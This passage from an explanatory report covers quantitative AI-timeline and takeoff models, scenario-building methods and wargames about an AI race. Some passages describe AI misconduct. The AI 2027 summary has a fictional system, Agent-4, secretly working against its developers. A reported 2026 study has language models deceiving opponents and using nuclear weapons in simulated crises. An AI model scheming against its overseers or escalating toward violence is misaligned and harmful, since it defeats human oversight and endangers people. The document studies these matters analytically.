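In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, put the loop into a much larger model, the Full Takeoff Model, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from helping with research to far surpassing people. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario "AI 2027", describes how Davidson's model works.

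Its main inputs are the growth of computing power, the amount needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can), and the gap between automating 20% of tasks and all of them. The training requirement comes from comparisons with the human brain. The model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, research effort rises and software improves, with diminishing returns as in the equation for S. Multiplying the software level by the training compute gives effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next. The model outputs a date for AGI and the speed of the takeoff.

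The settings Davidson chose put the date at 2040. Compute and software have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The Full Takeoff Model concentrates on research, while *GATE* (2025) gives more attention to the economy that funds it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built GATE from three modules. The first converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates how this changes total economic output, part of which people reinvest in AI, so the feedback loop includes investment as well as research. Users can change the assumptions on a website and see the resulting paths for growth, consumption, investment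 and automation.

In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much society consumes and invests to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. In the basic version, the planner also knows how AI will develop. This setup makes the model solvable without assumptions about competition between companies, but the results show the best level of investment if AI developed as assumed, which may differ from what actual investors do. An optional module makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, so the planner tends to invest more cautiously. Another accounts for companies underinvesting because they don't receive all the benefits of their research.

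Epoch AI says GATE leaves out several things, including data shortages, new kinds of work that appear as old ones disappear, and productivity growth unrelated to AI. GATE also allows only two extremes for workers displaced by AI, in which either they all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't do yet or they never work again. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

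### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project published a model with three stages in December 2025. Like the Full Takeoff Model, it takes projections of compute and human researchers as inputs, but it uses AI's performance on tests, rather than comparisons with the human brain, to estimate how much effective compute important milestones require.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The modellers estimate when it will arrive using time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the AI completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. The modellers extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length that they think corresponds to full automation of coding. They also allow for AI's help with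 research, slower growth in compute, and the possibility that doublings of the time horizon become easier as horizons get longer.

The second stage runs from there to an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automated coding speeds up this stage, but less and less, because automated coders can set up experiments faster than the company's computers can run them. Better taste helps with this problem by getting more out of each experiment.

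In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the main output is the time until superintelligence. The project defines a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the feedback loop dies out and progress has to wait for more compute.

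To test for a pure feedback effect, the project models what would happen if only research taste improved, with no extra compute or coding. With its median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. This resembles the λ = 0.8 case above, although the quantity that doubles is different. But the settings are very uncertain, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster.

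### How ranges become dates

These percentages come from a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses new random values for the uncertain settings and produces one possible future timeline. Together, the runs give a distribution of dates.

The simple loop is enough to show how this works. Suppose an analyst thinks that λ is equally likely to be 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and that the first doubling is equally likely to take 8, 12 or 18 months. For the nine combinations, the time needed for ten doublings is, in years:

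3.9, 5.8, 6.7, 8.7, 10, 13.5, 15, 20.2, 30.3

The median is 10 years and the average is 12.7. The distribution has a long tail on the late side because a slow start and slowing doublings multiply each other, while the early combinations are close together.

Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had the same shape, with a 10% chance by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032, and 90% only by 2085. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. A Monte Carlo simulation reflects uncertainty about the settings, but every run uses the same equations, so it can't show how wrong the equations might be.

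The ranges can also depend on one another. The AI Futures Project assumes that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste probably does too. As a result, 35% of simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 have a feedback loop stronger than the typical one in the group's earlier model, about twice the share among all simulations.

This is a conditional forecast. An early coder is evidence that AI improves easily, but it doesn't follow that delaying the coder would weaken the loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, suspects that a delay could even make the takeoff faster, because companies would have far more computers by then. The simulations could help settle this if someone imposed a delay on each run and kept everything else the same, instead of comparing early runs with late ones.

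### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines

The earlier model accompanied "AI 2027" in April 2025. With its median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew ever faster and in September 2028 if they grew at a steady rate. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the assumption of ever faster growth had too little support and largely determined the result.

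In that version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, then any number of doublings takes less than 50 months in total. Going from a horizon of one hour to about 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 11 doublings and 34 months. If AI's horizon today were a thousand times shorter, under four seconds, reaching the same goal would take 21 doublings but only 45 months. The shorter starting horizon would therefore delay the goal by about ten months, compared with 50 months if every doubling took five months. titotal pointed out that it is strange to base a forecast on measurements of what AI can do today when the result hardly depends on them.

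The modellers favour the faster curve partly on theoretical grounds. AI may at some point be better than people at tasks of any length, and its time horizon would then be infinite, which a steady trend never reaches. This is a fair argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but the date depends on when the bend begins and how sharp it is, and the argument doesn't establish either. In the December model, Kokotajlo found that switching to a steady trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, with his other settings unchanged. A faster steady trend, doubling about every four months, gave 2030.

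Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some mistakes, said they would fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and said nobody else had published a better model. Both points seem reasonable, but the best available model can still be weak, and its conclusion can be possible even if the model provides little evidence for it.

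In December the AI Futures Project acknowledged further problems with the old model. It had ignored diminishing returns to software research, so if AI doubled the speed of research once, progress would continue twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting β to zero in the equation for S. With λ and β both at 1 and a growing workforce, a permanent doubling of effort speeds up progress for a while, but S ends up only twice as high as it would have been otherwise. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help researchers on the way to the superhuman coder.

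### Where the extra five years came from

The new model's median settings put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one with the faster curve. The project broke down the change:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, including the correction for diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
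| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The delay was a little over three years when measured against the steady curve. The project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than the new evidence since April 2025. At least three of the five years came from errors in how the model represented research, which more data on time horizons wouldn't have revealed.

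Published ranges of dates are therefore easy to misread. Someone who saw the old model's distribution might reasonably have treated a date well outside it as very unlikely, when the real risk was that an equation was missing a term. Lifland was partly protected from this mistake because he didn't trust his own model. He put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, while the model's output was December 2028.

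Independent testing is another protection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that people outside the AI companies test influential models of this kind by challenging the main assumptions, varying them openly and comparing the results with events. So far, much of this testing has depended on volunteers like titotal.

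### Earlier dates again in 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to the middle of 2030. This time the reasons were mostly empirical. METR had revised its measurements, and new AI systems had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6's performance also persuaded Kokotajlo that an Automated Coder might need a time horizon of one year instead of three.

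That last change shows how much the method depended on a guess about which time horizon corresponds to replacing every programmer. Nobody knows what that horizon is, or even whether it is finite. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. By then the project had redefined the Automated Coder as an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

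A simple version of the uplift method, which its authors prefer, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

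The evidence for today's uplift is poor, but the estimated wait depends on the uplift less than one might expect. A METR study found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. The wait would be 33 months if the true figure were 1.2 and 13 months if it were 4.

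The full model gives somewhat earlier dates because progress in it speeds up as AI automates more of the work. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update quoted the results with Kokotajlo's settings from the model's website. Anchored to uplift, the model gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the project, thought his own results were too confident, so he lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

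Overall, the project's dates became slightly earlier and its forecasters slightly more confident, partly because all three methods gave similar answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because all three methods use the same projections of compute and the same equations for research. The forecasters also chose each method's settings themselves and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift parameters. Revenue is only loosely connected to capability, because it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

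The August update also changed how the model treats software improvements, which matters when comparing the dates. The old model assumed companies could use them at once. The new one simulates the training run needed to put them into an AI system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It can also help estimate what would happen if a government restricted the compute available for training.

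The project also clarified that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had previously been unclear whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing development, and some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely should therefore expect later dates than these, even if she agrees with every equation.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

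The loop at the start of this section took it for granted that research effort rises in proportion to S. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether it does. They define self-sustaining acceleration with three quantities, whose product must be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software on AI capability) > 1

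The return to research is λ / β. If progress has been steady, it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so they don't need separate estimates of λ and β. They assume that both software and effort have tripled every year, which makes the return 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that doubling S raises the score by about 4.5 points. The loop would just sustain itself if those 4.5 points also doubled research effort, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

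To estimate the actual effect, they compared two of Anthropic's AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. At this rate, doubling S raises effort by a little under 50%. If β is 1 and no other input grows, each doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

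The loop may be even weaker than this, because the fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate and applies to engineers' work, while research also depends on compute. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the effect of the latest points may be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its models from 2025.

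The result also depends on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on which kinds of progress are counted and at what scale. If software improves 2.5 times a year and effort still triples, the threshold rises to 18% per point. If software improves tenfold, it falls to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. Pairing tenfold improvement with a tripling of effort may be unfair, since the tenfold estimate is recent and effort has probably been growing faster lately too. Even so, these numbers support no conclusion stronger than "probably not yet", and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

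A loop that can't sustain itself can still make AI progress much faster than it would be without AI's help. The condition only concerns what would happen if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Growth continues as long as companies keep adding them, and money from better AI pays for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calculation for simplicity and because they expect it to be slower. They also note little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise economic output. In one survey they cite, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

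Conversely, a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself might not transform the economy. AI could become extremely good at making training code more efficient, which is easy to check automatically, without improving as much at work where success is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Forecasters who watch only coding benchmarks could mistake narrow acceleration for general progress.

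Software improvements may also depend on growing compute more than the simple equations allow. Some methods work well only in very large training runs, so a company whose compute stopped growing might discover better algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. Political opposition could stop that growth. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A model that extends past growth in compute leaves out this possibility unless someone adds a variable for it.

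## Scenarios built by consistency checks, storytelling and role-play

Wars, treaties and protests can change how AI develops, but they are hard to model with equations because nobody has measured how strongly one affects another. Analysts can include them in scenarios without estimating a full set of probabilities. They can list possible outcomes and discard inconsistent combinations, write out one future in detail, or ask people to play presidents and company heads and see what they do.

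### Discarding combinations that don't fit

In morphological analysis, an analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the values each one can take, forms every combination, and discards those with values that can't occur together. Three dimensions with two values each give eight combinations. If one pair of values is impossible, two of the eight contain it and six remain.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built this way for policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions:

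- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks with more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Are safeguards good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to make AI systems share their developers' goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
- Is the leading US developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
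- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Can anyone download a very large AI model and run it (an "open-weight" model)?
- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win an AI race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed to binding limits on AI development?

The Centre dropped other factors because they were too early or too late in the causal chain. For example, it dropped public backlash because backlash would matter mainly by making a treaty or a halt in development more likely, and job loss because it depends largely on what AI can do. These choices depend on an implicit causal graph, although the Centre didn't draw one.

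The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre published four rules for discarding some of them:

- There can't be a government-backed race without automated AI research, because AI would probably not become a security priority without it.
- One developer can't be a year ahead of everyone while the US lead over China is under a year, unless there is a treaty.
- Combinations with powerful open-weight models and effective safeguards are possible, but less useful to policymakers than those with misuse.
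- If AI research isn't automated, AI will be less capable, so the lack of a reliable way to align it matters less.

These rules leave 210 combinations. The Centre's staff then grouped them into about ten storylines by discussing which differences would matter to a policymaker, so the staff's judgement narrowed the set much more than the published rules did.

A rule about what fits together can also contain a causal claim. The first rule assumes that automated research leads to a race between governments, but a race could come first and pay for the automation. A combination of answers has no dates, so it doesn't show which came first. The second rule seems to assume that the front-runner is American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the leading US developer would still count as less than a year ahead of China.

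The third rule could mislead someone who treats the scenarios as a sample of possible futures. Powerful open-weight models would always appear with weak safeguards, because the Centre deliberately left out the alternative. The Centre also gave the scenarios no likelihoods, so counting those that contain a disaster is not a way to estimate its probability.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

The five published scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control its development. In "Plateau", progress slows. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the US and China compete. "Diplomacy" is about cooperation after a serious incident. In "Takeoff", AI automates its own improvement.

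Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", a company gambles in 2027 on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any previous public model. In one ending, the run achieves little, investors leave, and people gradually find good uses for cheap, modest AI. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival then releases an open-weight model of similar ability, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and uncensored versions spread online and set off a wave of cyber attacks. The result of the training run doesn't fully explain the difference between the endings, because the second also depends on the rival's release and the failure of the safeguards.

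Twenty outside experts helped revise the scenarios. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some feedback suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead. It therefore wrote an ending for each outcome. It also added numbers, such as the size of the largest training run each year, but chose them to match the stories.

Policymakers can use a set like this to look for policies that work in several futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* warns against betting heavily on one outcome and identifies 20 options for Europe. GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six uncertainties into five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It left out new UK government policies so that officials can add one and consider what would change. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five.

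### Cross-impact balances

Checking pairs one at a time can miss the effect of a third outcome. Two outcomes may work against each other and still occur together because a third supports them. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001, partly to deal with complicated influences like this. It is related to Gordon and Helmer's cross-impact method, but uses rough scores instead of probabilities.

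Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure:

1. Experts list the dimensions and the possible outcomes of each.
2. For every pair of outcomes from different dimensions, they score how strongly the first directly promotes or hinders the second, usually from −3 to +3.
3. For each combination, the analyst adds up the scores that every possible outcome receives from the chosen outcomes in the other dimensions.
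4. A combination survives if each chosen outcome scores at least as high as every alternative in its own dimension.

In symbols, let zᵢ be the chosen outcome in dimension i, and let C(zᵢ, l) be the score for its influence on outcome l. A combination survives if, for every dimension j and every alternative l in that dimension,

Σ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σ C(zᵢ, l)

where each sum runs over the other dimensions.

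In an invented example, AI progress can be fast or slow, the United States and China can race or sign a treaty, and licensing can be strict or loose. Each row in the table below shows how one outcome affects an outcome in each of the other two dimensions. The opposite outcomes (slow progress, a treaty and loose licensing) get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| Influence of | on fast progress | on a race | on strict licensing |
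|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | −1 |
| Race | +2 | – | −2 |
| Treaty | −2 | – | +2 |
| Strict licensing | −1 | −1 | – |
| Loose licensing | +1 | 0 | – |

The combination of fast progress, a race and strict licensing fails because loose licensing would score higher than strict licensing. Strict licensing gets +1 from fast progress and −2 from the race, a total of −1. Fast progress gets +2 from the race and −1 from strict licensing, a total of +1, so it beats slow progress, which gets −1. The race also has a total of +1. The next table shows the totals for all eight combinations.

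| Combination | Fast progress | Race | Strict licensing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, race, strict | +1 | +1 | −1 | fails on licensing |
| Fast, race, loose | +3 | +2 | −1 | survives |
| Fast, treaty, strict | −3 | +1 | +3 | fails on progress and treaty |
| Fast, treaty, loose | −1 | +2 | +3 | fails on all three |
| Slow, race, strict | +1 | −3 | −3 | fails on all three |
| Slow, race, loose | +3 | −2 | −3 | fails on progress and race |
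| Slow, treaty, strict | −3 | −3 | +1 | survives |
| Slow, treaty, loose | −1 | −2 | +1 | fails on licensing |

The two remaining combinations are fast progress in a race with loose licensing, and slow progress under a treaty with strict licensing. In the first, fast progress promotes strict licensing, but the race hinders it more strongly. An analyst who checked only pairs might have rejected fast progress with loose licensing and so missed this scenario.

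The example contains a feedback loop, because a race speeds up progress and fast progress encourages a race. Such a loop would be a problem in an ordinary Bayesian network, but it isn't one here because the analyst is looking for self-sustaining combinations.

The scores can also help answer questions about interventions. Suppose outside pressure forces the two governments into a treaty whatever else happens. The analyst fixes that outcome, no longer requires it to outscore the alternative, and checks the other two dimensions. Only slow progress with strict licensing passes. If the analyst fixes strict licensing instead, fast progress with a race and slow progress with a treaty both pass. So in this model a treaty determines the other two outcomes, but strict licensing alone could leave the race going.

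### How much the scores can tell us

A small change in a score can change which futures survive. Suppose fast progress frightens governments more than the example assumes, and its influence on strict licensing is +3 instead of +1. The racing future then survives only with strict licensing. At +2, strict and loose licensing tie, and both versions survive. Experts could reasonably disagree about all three scores, so an analyst should check which futures still survive when the scores change.

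Weimer-Jehle also describes a way to search for surviving combinations from any starting point. The analyst replaces all failing outcomes at once with their highest-scoring alternatives, then repeats the check. In the invented example, slow progress with a treaty and loose licensing becomes the surviving treaty future after one change. But four of the eight combinations end up switching forever between "fast, treaty, loose" and "slow, race, strict". Replacing one outcome at a time can remove such a cycle without changing which combinations survive, so the cycle doesn't mean that half of all real futures are unstable.

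In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations pass the consistency check. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, even though neither influences the other directly. Checking a list of direct influences for consistency can therefore reveal indirect connections that nobody entered.

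Scoring a small model takes a moderate amount of work. The Centre's nine yes-or-no questions would need 288 scores, or half that if opposite outcomes always got opposite scores. Adding up scores can't represent a campaign that has an effect only after an accident, a limitation shared by the noisy-OR rule. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, counts such influences among the method's limitations and adds that the method is used to study mental models of reality, not reality itself. If every expert wrongly believes that a treaty would slow AI down, the futures that pass the consistency check will be consistent with that belief but wrong.

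### How the AI Futures Project wrote "AI 2027"

A combination of outcomes that passes a consistency check still lacks a story connecting them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, works forwards from the present. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until the ending, then discarded the draft and started again. According to *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

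The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By September 2027, its researchers suspect that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the press in October, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence isn't conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which development continues, and a "slowdown" ending.

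The team first wrote the race ending, which it found the most plausible continuation. It then returned to the committee's decision and wrote the slowdown ending, the course of events it thought most likely to leave humans in control. The two endings therefore don't represent equally likely outcomes. The team also doesn't recommend the slowdown ending, since it disagrees with many of the choices people make in it.

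The team chose the slowdown ending's good outcome in advance and then looked for the most plausible way to reach it, so the difference between the endings is not an estimate of the effect of the committee's decision. To estimate that effect, the team would have had to change the decision and then write what seemed most likely to happen next, even if it went badly. The slowdown ending shows how things could go well after a decision to slow down, but not how often they would.

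The year in the title is also easy to misunderstand. The team first chose 2027 because it was one member's median forecast for AGI, and worked on the story and the quantitative model side by side. By publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total probability passes 50%.

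Readers still treated the title as a deadline. The AI Futures Project added a clarification in November 2025, but HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays The Guardian, still presented later dates as a sign that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. He had moved his forecast, but an event not happening in its most likely year wouldn't by itself have been a reason to move it. The article also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling the scenario a work of fiction. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade.

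### Testing a policy by writing it out

The team's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), instead describes what the team thinks governments should do. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team used the scenario partly to test its own proposals, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and the places where the story becomes hard to write are the proposal's weak points.

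The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives several examples. Someone who wants "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may discover that they can't say who would do what. Retraining displaced workers stops sounding sensible once AI in the story can do the new jobs too. A plan to beat China to AGI needs to include what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up.

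The project team found a mistake in its own plan in the same way. In its story, the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could replace the best programmers, but much of the technology needed to verify such an agreement didn't exist. The team added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed its real policy priorities.

In the licensing example, the method might begin with officials refusing a company permission to train a new model. The company could then train it in a country without licensing, or keep each training run just small enough not to need a permit. In the causal graph, the arrow from licensing to harm combined all these responses into a few probabilities. The story gives the modeller a reason to add a variable for training abroad, and experts can then estimate how often companies would do it.

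The project's main test is whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. If two countries sign a treaty, the author should ask how each might try to escape it. A reader commenting on the proposal objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The project allows for mistakes and ignorance as long as the author states the reason. But that makes the test less strict, because an author can explain almost any choice by a leader's personality.

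Passing the test is a low bar, as the project acknowledges. A plausible story in which a policy helps doesn't show that the policy is good overall, because it may do harm in other plausible stories. According to the project, the biggest danger is becoming attached to one scenario. As with Carlsmith's chain of premises, a story made of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Writing it in detail may still make it seem more likely, because people tend to judge events as more probable when they can easily imagine them.

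This objection applies more strongly to using a story to set priorities than to using it to find mistakes. The missing verification technology would be a problem for any treaty that depends on it, however unlikely the rest of the story is. But how much to spend on that technology depends on how probable such a treaty is, and one story can't establish that probability. The project responds by writing several scenarios with different starting points and preferring policies that work in many of them. This is similar to the Centre for Future Generations' approach, but the project describes each future in more detail and tries less to cover them all.

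### A session of Intelligence Rising

A single author decides what every character does, and may make rivals more cooperative or more foolish than they would be. In a role-play, different people make those decisions. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI that would radically transform society. It was free-form when it began in 2018, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019.

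Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn represents a period of time in which the teams choose policies and research to pursue, and can negotiate with one another. A technology tree shows which advances must come before others. Facilitators decide what the teams' actions achieve and describe the new state of the world before starting the next turn.

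In 2024, people who run the exercise published what facilitators had observed in 43 games over four years. Races between developers tended to make the simulated world less stable, and international cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

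Some of these findings partly reflect the game's rules. Players who start as competitors trying to build transformative AI will probably race, so their racing is weak evidence of what real companies would do. The breakdown of agreements is more informative, because players had chosen to make them. But the facilitators who reported these patterns also judged the results of players' actions, and a facilitator who expects treaties to fail may make them fail more often.

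### What players' choices can show

Players can reveal moves the designers hadn't thought of and show whether a rule gives someone a reason to cheat. The AI Futures Project similarly values its tabletop exercise because every participant follows the incentives of one role, which makes the story less likely to depend on somebody ignoring an obvious opportunity. One game is enough to show that a treaty has a loophole, provided the loophole would exist in the real treaty too.

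Games are a poor source of probabilities. If something never happened in 43 independent games, its true chance of happening in such a game could still be almost 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is much larger because the games share rules and facilitators, so they aren't independent. Players may also order attacks that a president wouldn't, because they don't risk losing a real war. Few of the people who might make these decisions in reality have played the games.

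Asking people who work in the industry avoids part of this problem. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, to imagine that one company had fully automated its AI research. The typical answer was that the company would be about three months ahead of its rivals and would give up only one of those months for safety. These people know the companies well, but most would not make this decision themselves, and a show of hands lets people see how others vote.

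Games could provide better causal evidence if researchers ran them as experiments. They could give a randomly chosen half of the groups a way to verify treaties, keep everything else the same and compare how many agreements lasted in each half. The difference would estimate the effect of verification on the players. Researchers would still have to judge whether the effect would apply to governments, but that is a much narrower question than whether the whole game resembles the world.

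### Language models as players

Games with human players take hours and need experts, so researchers have tried using language models as players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and 214 national security experts play separately through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models differed from the experts on individual actions and could be more aggressive.

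The researchers also had the models simulate discussions between team members, which turned out shallow and unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. This is a serious weakness in a role-play, which depends on players wanting different things. The lack of variation resembles the narrow agreement among SaferAI's simulated experts. However, these results come from 2024 models, which have since been replaced by much more capable ones.

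A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. They used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and no model ever gave in, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. The study had no human players for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this behavior comes from the models and how much from the rules of the game.

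Both studies concerned military crises, so they are only indirect evidence about how well language models could play companies and governments in a race to build AI. Because language models play quickly, a researcher could use them to run Intelligence Rising thousands of times with one rule changed, which would be impossible with people. The results would show how that rule affects the models' choices, and a smaller set of games with human experts could then test whether people respond the same way.

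## How people reason within a causal structure

Experts who fill in a Bayesian network have to judge how likely one event is when others have or haven't happened, and readers have to understand what the results imply. Psychologists test these skills by teaching people a small causal graph and asking questions whose answers follow from it. *Less is more* (2023) points out that most of this research uses simple structures and topics unfamiliar to the participants, such as an invented disease. None of the experiments below used AI specialists or questions about AI, so their lessons for models of AI's future are inferences.

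### Observing and intervening

People are fairly good at distinguishing an event they observe from one that somebody brings about. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, told students at the University of Texas that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D has occurred, then asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. Students who treat B's absence as evidence should doubt A, because A normally produces B. If they instead imagine an intervention on B, they cut the arrow from A to B, as Pearl's do-operator requires, and have no reason to change their minds about A.

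In the causal version, where the links read "A causes B", 79% of participants said that A would still have occurred. Only 36% said so in another version, where the links read "if A then B". The two versions had 238 participants in total.

The wording of the question also matters. Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown University about a rocket in which component A causes component B to operate. Asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68% said yes, compared with 89% when the question said B "were prevented from operating". Answering no to the first version isn't necessarily a mistake, since B might have stopped because A did.

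This suggests a simple way to improve the ambiguous questions that Gordon's experts answered. "How likely is large-scale harm if there is no licensing?" doesn't specify why there is no licensing. An interviewer who wants to know the effect of licensing could ask about a court striking down the licensing law on a technicality, a reason unrelated to recent accidents.

People also notice the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (Davis and Rehder, 2020) describes a 2005 experiment by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer about a fictional sleeping sickness. A mosquito bite raised the levels of several substances in the blood, including histamine and one called sonin. Participants learned one of two graphs, which differed only in the direction of one arrow, and saw data on 20 patients.

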